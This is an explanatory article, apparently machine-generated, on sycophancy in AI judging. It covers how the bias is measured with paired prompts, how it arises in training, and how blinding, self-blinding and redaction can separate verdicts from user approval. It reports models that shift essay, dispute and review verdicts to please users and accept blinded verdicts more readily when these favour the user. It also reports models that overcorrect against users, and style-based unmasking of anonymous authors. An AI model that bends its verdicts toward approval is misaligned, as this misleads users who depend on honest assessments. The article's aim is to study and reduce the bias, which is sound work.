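# Techniques for decoupling AI evaluative judgement from user approval

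## How user approval enters an AI's assessments, and how the bias is measured

People now ask AI models to assess things as well as produce them, for example by marking an essay, reviewing code, checking a proof, or deciding who behaved badly in a quarrel. These assessments are useful to the extent that they depend on the thing being assessed, but in practice they also depend on the person asking. AI models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. A model gives the same essay a better mark when the context suggests that the user wrote it, likes it, or badly wants it to be good. Approval-driven bias is the change in a model's assessment of the same content caused by cues about what the user wrote, believes or hopes to hear.

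The standard demonstration comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five AI assistants to comment on solutions to maths problems, model-written arguments and model-written poems. Then they asked again with one added sentence, in which the user said "I wrote" or "I really like" the piece, or "I did not write" or "I really dislike" it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original. The comments became more positive when the added sentence suggested that the user favoured the piece, and less positive when it suggested the opposite. For example, Claude 2 called an argument strong when the user said they liked it, but called the same argument not very convincing when the user said they didn't.

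Since the text under review never changed, the added sentence must have caused any systematic change in the comments. Prompts that differ only in the user cue, meaning any information that reveals the user's authorship, opinion, interest or feelings, are called paired prompts. Nearly all good evidence on the subject comes from them. One weakness of the 2023 test was that GPT-4 compared the comments as wholes, so a friendlier tone counted the same as a more favourable verdict.

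### The effect in newer models

The five assistants were Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long since replaced. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used the same family of feedback tasks on five Claude models of 2026. Many assistants now keep notes about a user between conversations, so the study also tested how such notes affect later judgements. In a first conversation, the user described a painful event, such as the loss of a pet or a job, asked for kindness, and mentioned a hobby where criticism hurts. The model then wrote itself a note. In a new conversation with the note loaded, it had to choose between two poems, the weaker of which was the user's.

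Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the user's weaker poem 21% of the time without a remembered note pleading for kindness and 55% of the time with it. Sonnet 5 went from 52.5% to 84%, and every model in the set shifted by at least 26 percentage points. The shift was smaller where the work contained a definite error. Sonnet 4.6 missed 22.0% of incorrect maths solutions without the note and 29.3% with it, while Claude Fable 5 went from overlooking the fallacy in 18.7% of flawed arguments to 24.2%. The weaker poem was the user's in both conditions, so these figures measure only what the note adds to any effect of authorship.

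*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that, using seven models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model judged 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It judged each post twice, once as a story about an unnamed narrator and once as a message from the user. In the user version, models did not fault between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the narrators they had faulted in the story version. The figure for GPT-5 was 40.6%. Shifts in the other direction were rare, but the sample for these was small. Claude had cleared only 6% of the narrators in the story version, about a dozen people.

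In this design, the narrator version came with a request to comment on the narrator's actions, whereas the user's version was just the post, with no question. Some of the criticism may be missing only because nobody asked for a verdict. Another comparison by Li and colleagues avoids this problem, because both versions come from the user and differ only in a line of background instructions about the user's recent mood. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the rate of dropped criticism by 12.9 points on average. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8.

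The bias also affects technical assessments. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) studies *code smells*, which are patterns in a program that suggest poor design, and reports that biased prompts changed as many as 72% of a model's verdicts on unchanged code. The cue can also come from outside the current conversation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models endorsed a claim that called for correction. Placing a profile of the user directly before the query raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points.

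### Preference training and what raters reward

The usual explanation for the bias is the way developers train assistants. A model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text (pre-training), then learns to imitate example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training usually follows, to make the model produce answers that people prefer or that a model of their ratings scores highly. Its classic form has three steps.

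1. The developer generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Thousands of people and prompts later, the developer has a large set of such choices.
2. The developer trains a reward model on the choices. This second model gives any answer a score, r, and its training fits the scores to the formula P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the rater picks A; a lead of one point means 73%.
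3. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant towards whatever scores higher.

Ground truth, meaning whether the content is correct regardless of who approves of it, affects this training only when a rater knows it and cares about it. If raters score agreement even slightly higher, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the assistant will learn to agree in order to earn a higher reward.

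Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of rater choices released by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised the odds of an answer being chosen, with the others held equal. It predicted held-out choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one that better matched the user's beliefs might therefore be chosen 56 times in 100.

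Even a small bias toward agreement in a reward model can matter when training optimizes strongly for its scores. Sharma and colleagues wrote up 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the mistake and explained it. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time, and the average crowd-worker preferred it in over 35% of cases. The team then had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 answers to each misconception and selected the one the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, roughly 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, whereas an ideal reward model that always ranked a truthful answer first would have brought that below 25%. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning (the third step above), sycophancy increased in feedback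 on the user's texts, which is the form of sycophancy closest to assessment, while the tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer to a factual question hardly changed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later regraded three sets of human choices and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set with raters from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. Who rates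 the answers, and under what instructions, seems to matter about as much as any general human preference for agreement.

People's preference for validation also has a limit. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complained in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic answers. Yu and Rau (2026) measured this in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, where about 1,000 participants read replies to workplace and personal conflicts. The replies ranged from openly critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose with the degree of validation up to a point and then fell. Raters with these preferences would reward a model for siding moderately with the user and penalize it for going further. This would train the model to favor users tactfully, which is harder to spot than flattery.

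*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the sharpest challenge to the standard account. Most studies test only the finished model and infer the cause. Yang and colleagues instead ran three sycophancy tests on copies of three small open models, which the developers had released after each stage of training. The models were SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and how far it protects the user's self-image when it gives advice.

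In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning, but before preference training, was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average, and left it level or lowered it in the others. On the self-image test, the score rose much more during supervised fine-tuning, by 27 to 35 points depending on the model. Yang and colleagues also located a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and checked which training texts activated it most. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every case were fine-tuning sets.

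These results show fairly convincingly that sycophancy need not start in preference training, and that a repair confined to that stage would leave most of it in place. But they only partly overturn the earlier account, because human approval may still be a cause. Larger commercial models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already been through preference training, so their examples may have passed on the raters' tastes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this. Within the preference data, the chosen answers also activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones in all three model families. And none of the three tests measures whether a model grades work differently when there is a sign that the user wrote it, which is the behaviour that rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

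Models may defer to users for reasons other than seeking approval. If a model were seeking the user's approval, the user's beliefs should sway it less when the user won't see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. They added a user's false belief to a multiple-choice question and told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The false belief swayed the answers about equally in both conditions. The same claim swayed them more when the prompt credited it to an expert or a reference work, and less when the prompt credited it to a neutral third party. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight.

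Their result covers factual questions, and the models were told in both conditions that only correctness counted, which may have reduced any effect of the audience. Still, it is a good reason to define approval-driven bias by how a cue changes the verdict, not by motive. It is also a reason to distinguish cues by how much evidence they carry. A user's opinion about the answer to a chemistry question may carry a little, while "I wrote this" carries almost none about whether a proof is valid, and "I've had a terrible week" carries none.

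### Defining the bias

Let J be the assessment, x the content and c the user cue. The approval-driven bias on that item is

B(x, c) = J(x, c) − J(x, no cue).

J can be a mark out of ten, the number of faults reported, or, for a yes-or-no verdict, the share of repeated runs in which the model approves. The formula needs no ground truth because it measures only whether the mark changes, so a researcher can use it on poems, where nobody can say what the right mark is. For the same reason, a bias of zero doesn't show that the mark is right.

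This example shows what to report when there is more than one item. Suppose two essays deserve 5 and 7 out of ten by a standard fixed in advance, and four judges mark each essay twice, first with no cue and then with "I wrote this" in the prompt.

| Judge | Essay 1 (deserves 5) | Essay 2 (deserves 7) | Mean signed bias | Mean absolute bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 → 9 | 7 → 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 → 6 | 7 → 8 | +1 | 1 |
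| C | 2 → 2 | 4 → 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 → 5 | 4 → 7 | +3 | 3 |

Judge A's bias is +4 on one essay and −4 on the other, so its marks shift by four points because of a fact that has nothing to do with the essays. Its mean signed bias, which keeps the plus and minus signs, is zero, which makes A look better than B on that figure alone. Its mean absolute bias, which drops the signs before averaging, is 4. Developers still need the signed figure, because the absolute one doesn't show whether the user's presence makes a model flatter its users or overcorrect against them.

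The absolute figure can overstate bias because models give somewhat different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Even a judge that ignores the cue completely will show some change between two runs, and dropping the signs makes that change look like bias. The remedy is to run each prompt several times and compare the change under the cue with the change between two runs of an identical prompt.

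Judges C and D show that making a model harsher does not necessarily make it less swayed by user approval, though much of the practical advice on flattery assumes it does. Severity is the level of J, whereas approval-driven bias is how J changes with the user's cue. C is independent of the user, but it marks every essay three points too low. D is just as harsh when there is no cue and gives way completely when there is one. D's marks with the cue are the deserved ones, so accuracy in one condition does not prove independence.

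Approval-driven bias can also make real models too critical. Liang and colleagues reversed their experiment by having the user, in the first conversation, describe a setback caused by feedback that had missed errors and complain of being reassured instead of corrected. Without notes from that conversation, the five models alleged flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments; with notes, the figure reached 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7 and 53.9% for Fable 5. When the user's poem was the stronger of two, Opus 4.7's preference for it fell from 55% to 24%. These users had signalled that they wanted criticism, and the models criticised their work whether or not it deserved it. A test set made up only of flawed work could not have revealed this bias, because every allegation of a flaw would have been correct.

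A stubborn model can also appear independent. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source such as a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though the suggestion was correct in half of the questions. System prompts that warned the models against sycophancy reduced their deference to trustworthy sources as well as to users.

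Researchers have built several measures on paired prompts, and they differ in what they can miss. A prompt with no cue is an awkward baseline, because a model may well treat someone who pastes in a poem and asks for comments as the poem's author. Comparing two opposite cues avoids this problem. Sharma and colleagues, for example, compared "I wrote" and "I really like" with their negations. *SWAY* (2026) takes the share of prompts on which the model adopts a given position when the user leans towards it, divides that by the share when the user leans away, and takes the logarithm of the result. If the shares are 80% and 40%, the score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A model that ignores the user's leaning scores zero. Each share is an average over many prompts, so shifts in opposite directions cancel, as they do for Judge A.

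*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from agreement that reflects a model's own views. A model that agrees with a user who says remote work is better may be deferring to the user or may already hold that opinion, so the test also presents a user who says office work is better. The model counts as sycophantic on the topic if it agrees with each user more than 60% of the time, and as opinionated if its two agreement rates differ by more than 40 percentage points.

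Some measures rate a single response instead of comparing responses to paired prompts. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) uses a scale whose top score, 5, is for praise that is specific and in proportion to the user's contribution. This detects a model that overpraises everyone, which paired prompts would miss, but the rater has to know how good the contribution was.

Whatever the measure, J has to capture only the verdict, not how it is delivered. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.6 was told to rewrite people's replies to posters in personal conflicts so that they engaged more warmly with the other side's view but kept the original verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the warmer versions scored substantially higher on the usual measures of social sycophancy. A judge that gently tells a novice that the proof fails has still given the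 right verdict. This weakens some of the evidence above, including the 2023 feedback test and the self-image scores in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, because part of the measured effect may be a difference in tone. The poem choices and the code verdicts are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure whether a decision changes.

### Where the link to approval can be cut

A user's wishes can influence an AI's verdict at several points, and a designer can intervene at any of them. Blinding removes cues about the user from the judge's input, and can be done by a person, a program or, in self-blinding experiments, the model itself. A simpler step is to reword the request, since "is this argument sound?" reveals less of the user's view than "I'm sure this argument is sound". The model can also report to a third party, so that it has no author to placate and faces no pushback from one.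 *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) found that under such pushback, eight current models came to endorse 77.0% of users' personal choices but only 1.3% of false claims about settled facts. In training, developers can replace ratings with faults that exist whether or not anyone approves, such as a deliberately planted bug or a failing test. They can also constrain the verdict by having the judge answer a list of narrow questions or choose between two answers instead of giving a single overall mark. Finally, a procedure can assign one party in advance to attack the work and another to defend it, whatever the user hopes to hear.

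## Hiding authorship and user opinion from the judging model

A judge can't adjust its verdict to please the user if it doesn't know which party is the user or what the user hopes to hear. Institutions used this technique, called blinding, long before AI. Universities mark exam scripts by candidate number, and many journals hide authors' names from referees. Users of AI models rarely anonymise their messages, so the system has to do it for them.

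Suppose a user writes that she and her brother have inherited a piano. She wants to sell it, and he wants to keep it, although he hasn't played for ten years. She says she has been dreading the argument for weeks and asks the model to agree that she is being reasonable. A blinding procedure would handle this message in five steps.

1. A program or a model marks everything that shows who the user is or what she wants. Here that means "I", "my brother", the dread and the closing appeal.
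2. It rewrites the message with neutral labels. The siblings become Person K and Person T, with the letters drawn at random so that no label always means the user. The ten years without playing stay in because they bear on the dispute, while the dread comes out. The appeal becomes a plain question about which of the two has the better case.
3. It sends the rewritten text to a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with no earlier messages, stored notes or user profile.
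4. It records the verdict, ideally from two runs with the order of the parties swapped, because judges can favour whichever side they read first.
5. Only then does it look up which letter stood for the user, and pass the verdict to an assistant that writes the reply.

A single piece of work, such as an essay, needs less rewriting and can go to the judge as "Submission 14", with no information about who sent it. In either case, a tempting shortcut is to save a second model call by skipping the fresh context and adding a line to the original prompt that tells the model to ignore who is asking.

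### Asking a model to disregard the user

An experiment from January 2026 tested that shortcut against real blinding. The researchers prepared 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan, an inheritance or the custody of a child. Each dispute had one set of facts and two accounts of them, one from each party, and the model always saw both accounts. The prompt presented one account as the user's side and the other as the opponent's, then asked the model which side it would take, "You" or "Them". Swapping which party was the user and which account came first gave four versions of every dispute, or 240 prompts in all, with the rest of the text unchanged.

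The researchers measured how strongly the model leaned towards each answer. Before it writes a word, a language model gives every candidate a raw score called a logit, and only the differences between these scores matter. If "You" scores d higher than "Them", the model is e^d times as likely to answer "You". A lead of zero means even odds, a lead of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 5 means about 148 to 1. For each dispute, the researchers took party A's lead when A was the user and subtracted A's lead when A was the opponent:

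shift = L(A, user is A) − L(A, user is B).

A judge that decides on the accounts alone has a shift of zero. The average shift towards the user was 16.10 logits for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 9.34 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise give each party a 50% chance of winning, a shift of 9.34 raises that chance to about 99% when the party is the user and lowers it to about 1% when it is the opponent.

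However, logits exaggerate differences between near-certainties. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6 logits without changing the verdict, so the averages don't show how many verdicts changed. They also hide some variation between disputes. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60, but GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority, and those cases partly offset the others in its signed average.

The researchers then added one of three instructions to the prompt, telling the model not to be sycophantic or biased towards the person asking, to ignore the fact that one party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 logits under all three. The last two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias, but a significant bias of between 2.5 and 6.6 logits remained. The instruction not to be sycophantic moved it to −5.94, so the model now sided against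 users because they were users.

That overshoot is to be expected when an instruction gives the direction of the correction but not its size. An exact correction would require measuring how far the user's identity had shifted the model's verdict on this dispute, and that would require the verdict the model would have reached without that information.

The same researchers found a similar problem with race and gender. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to award someone a scholarship or give a patient priority for a kidney, and compared each answer with the one the model gave when the description omitted race and gender. Asking the model what it would have decided had it not known these facts could move its answer further from the blinded one. The researchers also tried showing the model the full description, then a version without race and gender, and asking it to consider only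 the second. This did not remove the bias either, since the original was still in the context. Deleting a user cue from a later message therefore doesn't blind the model if the earlier message remains.

### Consulting a blinded copy

A model can get close to finding out what it would have thought without knowing a fact by asking a fresh copy of itself, which people can't do. The researchers gave both models a tool that sends a prompt of the model's choosing to a new instance that has seen none of the conversation. They call this self-blinding. The researchers also supplied the copy's answer themselves, to test how models use a blinded opinion separately from how well they redact. In the disputes, the copy had read a version that replaced "my side" and "their side" with the randomly lettered "Person D" and "Person Q".

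On the race and gender decisions, both models overwhelmingly accepted the copy's answer, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict 79% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen also accepted favourable verdicts more readily, though its published rates can't all describe the same cases, because the overall rate of 85% is lower than both the 94% for verdicts that favoured the user and the 89% for those that didn't. For both models, the remaining bias in the disputes was much smaller than under instructions alone, but still statistically significant.

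The researchers take this selective acceptance as a sign that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but the models may not have been aware of it. The model deciding whether to accept the verdict could still see which side was the user's, so whatever biased its first answer could also have biased this decision. Either way, the remedy is to take the decision away from that model. If a program passes on the blinded verdict unchanged, the user-facing model can explain it but can't overrule it. If that model objects because the redaction dropped a fact that mattered, the system can add the fact in neutral form and run the blinded judge again.

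Self-blinding makes bias easier to audit than when it occurs within a single answer. The prompt to the copy and the copy's answer are both ordinary text, so an auditor can read what information the copy was given and see when the main model's judgement differs from the copy's.

Letting the model decide when to blind itself worked badly. Qwen used the tool often on the race and gender decisions but almost never on the disputes. GPT-4.1 used it in roughly 20% to 70% of disputes, depending on the instruction, and the copies often received too little information to judge the case. A dependable system would run the procedure on every assessment, not only when the model detects possible bias in its own judgement. This requires at least one more call and adds some delay, and it doubles the number of judging calls if the system also swaps the order of the parties.

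### AI reviewers and authors' names

Disputes are short, and blinding the judging model only requires hiding which party is the user. Peer review allows tests on whole pieces of work, because researchers can show an AI reviewer the same manuscript with and without its authors identified. The user in these experiments would usually be an editor or referee rather than an author, so the results show whether knowing the author changes a verdict, which is a broader question than whether the model is trying to please someone.

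*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini as a reviewer of ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, shown either with no author line or under invented names at one of four real universities. Naming an author made the model 1.7 percentage points less likely to recommend rejection, a drop of about a quarter of the average rate. In every field, papers also received lower quality scores under a less prestigious affiliation. Blinding removed an influence unrelated to the text, but it also made the model recommend rejection more often for papers that a leading journal had already accepted, so the extra rejections may well have been mistakes.

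The measured size of the effect depends partly on how precisely researchers compare ratings. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the author details. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated accepted papers higher under a highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and under a lower-ranked one in 7.4%. Ministral 8B looked almost neutral, with ties in 94.2% of comparisons. But a model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it gives one, and Ministral's average rating weighted by those probabilities was higher for the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and for the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. Most of these preferences were too small to change a whole-number rating, but they would matter if a venue ranked papers by the weighted average or if a paper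 sat close to a cutoff. Models also tended to give higher ratings to senior researchers than to undergraduates, and to authors with a hundred top publications than to authors with none.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that author identity had no effect on review scores. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 ICLR submissions with the authors hidden, placed at prestigious institutions or placed at obscure invented ones. Qwen's average scores out of ten were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Author identity also made no difference to how many planted errors the models caught.

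This is good evidence that affiliations don't affect some judges' scores, but these two also gave scores that depended little on the papers themselves. Their average scores fell between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of manuscripts, including one that human reviewers had scored at 3.4. When Alharbi gave them an ordinary review request, they found only 12.1% of the planted errors. Their judgements were independent of the author's name but inaccurate, like those of the judge in the previous section that marked every essay too low whoever wrote it.

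Information about how a text was produced can also sway a reviewer. ICLR now requires authors to say how they used AI, and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) varied only that statement in 150 submissions. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research had no significant effect on any of the six AI reviewers. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step, lowered a paper's rating by 0.48 points on a ten-point scale with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.19 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 when the models gave only a rating. In a simulated venue that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, these small penalties increased the share of accepted papers rejected on a second review by 16 and 18 percentage points, compared with a second review without the statement.

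Leysen and colleagues argue that even if experiments run by an AI agent deserve more suspicion, the models should have checked the code and the data, and instead they lowered the rating without checking anything. They suggest that venues keep requiring the statement but consider not showing it to the AI reviewer. The same arrangement would suit an assistant that needs to know who its user is for some purposes but not for assessment. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers, similarly recommends that editors remove names, affiliations and anything else that identifies the author before the model sees the text.

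An authorship label can shift a judging model's score even when it names nobody. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to score sets of 20 story ingredients, such as characters and events, that the same ten models had picked from a shared list of 200. The sets contained no prose, so a judge couldn't recognise anyone's style. Sets averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale when the prompt described them as the judge's own selection, and about 4.5 when it credited another language model. Who had really chosen the set made almost no difference. Compared with scores given without any label, "your own" tended to raise the score and "another model" to lower it. Replacing one authorship label with another can therefore bias the score, for example when a user's essay is relabelled as AI-written to hide that it is theirs.

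### Cues that survive redaction

The simplest leaks are words that the redaction misses. When the models in the self-blinding experiment redacted the race and gender cases themselves, some left in a pronoun that revealed the person's gender. A name in a file header, code comment or acknowledgement can similarly reveal the author. Alharbi removed the author block and acknowledgements from each manuscript, cropped the page headers that named the venue, and removed the whole reference list because researchers often cite themselves. Without the references, however, a reviewer is less able to check a paper's claims about earlier work.

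Letting a model rewrite the content carries a different risk, which is that it may change more than the labels. The self-blinding experiment started from an existing set of decision problems, in which a model had written a separate version for each race, gender and age. With the race term removed, only 8.5% of the groups that should have been identical were. One case about a military recruit described 60-year-olds as "young", "older" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender. The experiment replaced the set with templates, where a program changes only the marked words and the matching grammar. For blinding, too, a program that swaps names and pronouns is safer than a model that rewrites freely, which may soften one side's argument while changing the labels. Free text often needs some rewriting by a model, and comparing the two versions can then show whether any facts have changed.

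Even perfect relabelling can't correct a one-sided account. The 60 disputes gave both parties equal space, but the user with the piano has supplied only her own version. It mentions that her brother hasn't played for ten years but leaves out whatever he might say about her. A judge may side with Person K because Person K wrote the evidence. This isn't approval-driven bias, since a stranger who sent in the same story would get the same verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong in the user's favour. The judge can point out what is missing, or the system can ask the user for the other side's version before requesting a verdict.

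Writing style can also reveal an author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 conference, although neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public. It named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year. Clues in the content helped too. Among public peer reviews, it named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

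Howell and colleagues had already encountered this problem on a small scale, when GPT-4o-mini recognised who had written six of their ten papers. The papers were published after the model's training data ended, but earlier drafts and press coverage had appeared before then. The team altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify any author.

For most users, style alone reveals much less than these figures suggest. Fable 5.2 named only 2% of Reddit users with no recent activity in the forum, and 4% of short-story writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads. Desai and colleagues also told the models to name the authors, and did not test whether a judge asked only for a mark would identify the author anyway, or change the mark if it did. A judge that sees only the essay is fairly unlikely to identify a student whose essays have never been online, but it may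 identify a columnist who asks it to assess her next column.

Having another model paraphrase a text partly hides who wrote it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the style and keep the meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon each named the reviewer for about 41% of a set of private peer reviews before rewriting, and about 15% after. For research papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, presumably because the subject and method still pointed to the authors.

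*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) makes the rewriting more selective. An AI agent tries to identify the author and records which features it relied on, and its reasoning then guides the rewrite. Zhang and Zhang report that this makes authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning. Both methods suit text that loses little when reworded, such as a proof or a complaint about a landlord, but not an essay or a poem, where the judge also has to assess style.

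Before relying on the procedure, a designer can test for leaks by giving a separate model only the redacted disputes and having it guess which party is the user. Accuracy of about 50% is no better than chance, but 80% would mean the redaction leaks. The guesser should be at least as capable as the judge and have as much time to reason. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 named 8% of the Reddit accounts only slightly familiar to it at its lowest reasoning effort and 38% at its highest.

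### Memory and long conversations

This redaction doesn't help if the judge receives the user's history alongside the clean text. The previous section described notes that made models gentler with a user's weak poem. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects from ordinary use. In the study, 38 students spent two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they would normally have asked an AI, sending an average of 90 queries each. The team then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user might have done something wrong.

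With no history, between 30% and 73% of answers were sycophantic, depending on the model. Adding a short profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the conversations themselves raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Neither the profile nor the conversations significantly changed the rate for GPT-5.1. The profile's larger effect on the other models may be partly due to the accompanying prompt, which instructed the model to personalise its answer.

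Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with exchanges from a public dataset, the sycophancy rate rose by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figure is less reliable because the team had to drop more than half of these contexts after the model answered with nonsense. Still, this is a reason to give the judge a fresh context, since deleting personal details from the history would leave the unrelated conversations in place.

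A user's history can also reveal opinions the user never stated. Jain and colleagues asked two models to infer each student's politics from the two weeks of queries. 71% of the students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description of them at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. The models' explanations of policy questions came closer to a student's own views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred the student's politics correctly. A filter that looks for phrases such as "I believe" would find nothing to remove from such a history.

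Li and colleagues also tested the effect of a mood that the user had mentioned earlier in the conversation. On the Reddit conflicts, this information raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy rate by 17 to 25 percentage points.

The software around a model can add cues about who wrote a text. In an early run, Desai and colleagues noticed that the coding tool Claude Code had given the model the account holder's email address. When asked who had written a text by the account holder, the model quoted that address, so it could connect the text with the user without relying on the author's fame or style. The team ran most of its later tests through a direct connection to the models, without the tool's account information. A developer who wants a blinded judge should do the same, and should log the complete input that reaches the model, including anything the tool adds.

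### Adding the user back after the verdict

Hiding the user can remove information the judge needs. A beginner who has written a first short program needs different feedback from an engineer about to release one, and a blinded judge can't tell them apart. In most such cases, the judge needs to know which standard to apply, and a designer can state that without mentioning the user. The blinding step can replace "I'm a beginner and I worked really hard on this" with "Assess this as a first-year assignment", which keeps the relevant fact and removes the plea, provided that the system applies the standard to every submission of that kind and doesn't lower it on request.

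Other facts about the user should stay in the content given to the judge when they affect the answer. Whether a training plan is safe depends on the user's heart condition, so the content should include the condition but attribute it to "the runner". Expertise is harder to handle, because withholding a chemist's opinion about a reaction may make the judge less accurate. One way to keep the evidence is to give the judge the chemist's reasons without her credentials or her wish to be right. This works when the reasons can be checked, but it loses information when the expert knows more than she has written down.

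The rest can wait until the judge has recorded its verdict. A second model then receives the verdict, the list of faults and what the system knows about the user, and writes the reply. It can list every fault at once for the engineer, but explain the most important one first for the beginner, leave out jargon and suggest one thing to try next. It may change the order, tone and amount of explanation, but it may not change the verdict or drop a serious fault. The rewriting experiment with GPT-5.6 described earlier suggests that models can follow these rules, since the warmer replies nearly always kept the original verdict.

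However, that result came from rewriting other people's replies, and GPT-4.1 accepted blinded verdicts selectively when it knew which party was the user. A program should therefore copy the mark directly into the reply, and a check that hasn't seen the user's details can compare the faults in the reply with those on the judge's list. If the user objects with a new fact or argument, the system can put it through the same blinding steps and ask the judge again. If the objection contains only disappointment, the judge has nothing new to assess, so the assistant can respond kindly and leave the verdict unchanged.

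## Rewording the request in the third person or as a question

Blinding keeps the user's opinion out of the judge's input. A cheaper approach leaves the content of the opinion in the prompt and changes only its grammar. A user who thinks a proof holds up could send the model any of these four sentences:

- "I believe this proof is sound" states the claim and shows that the user holds it.
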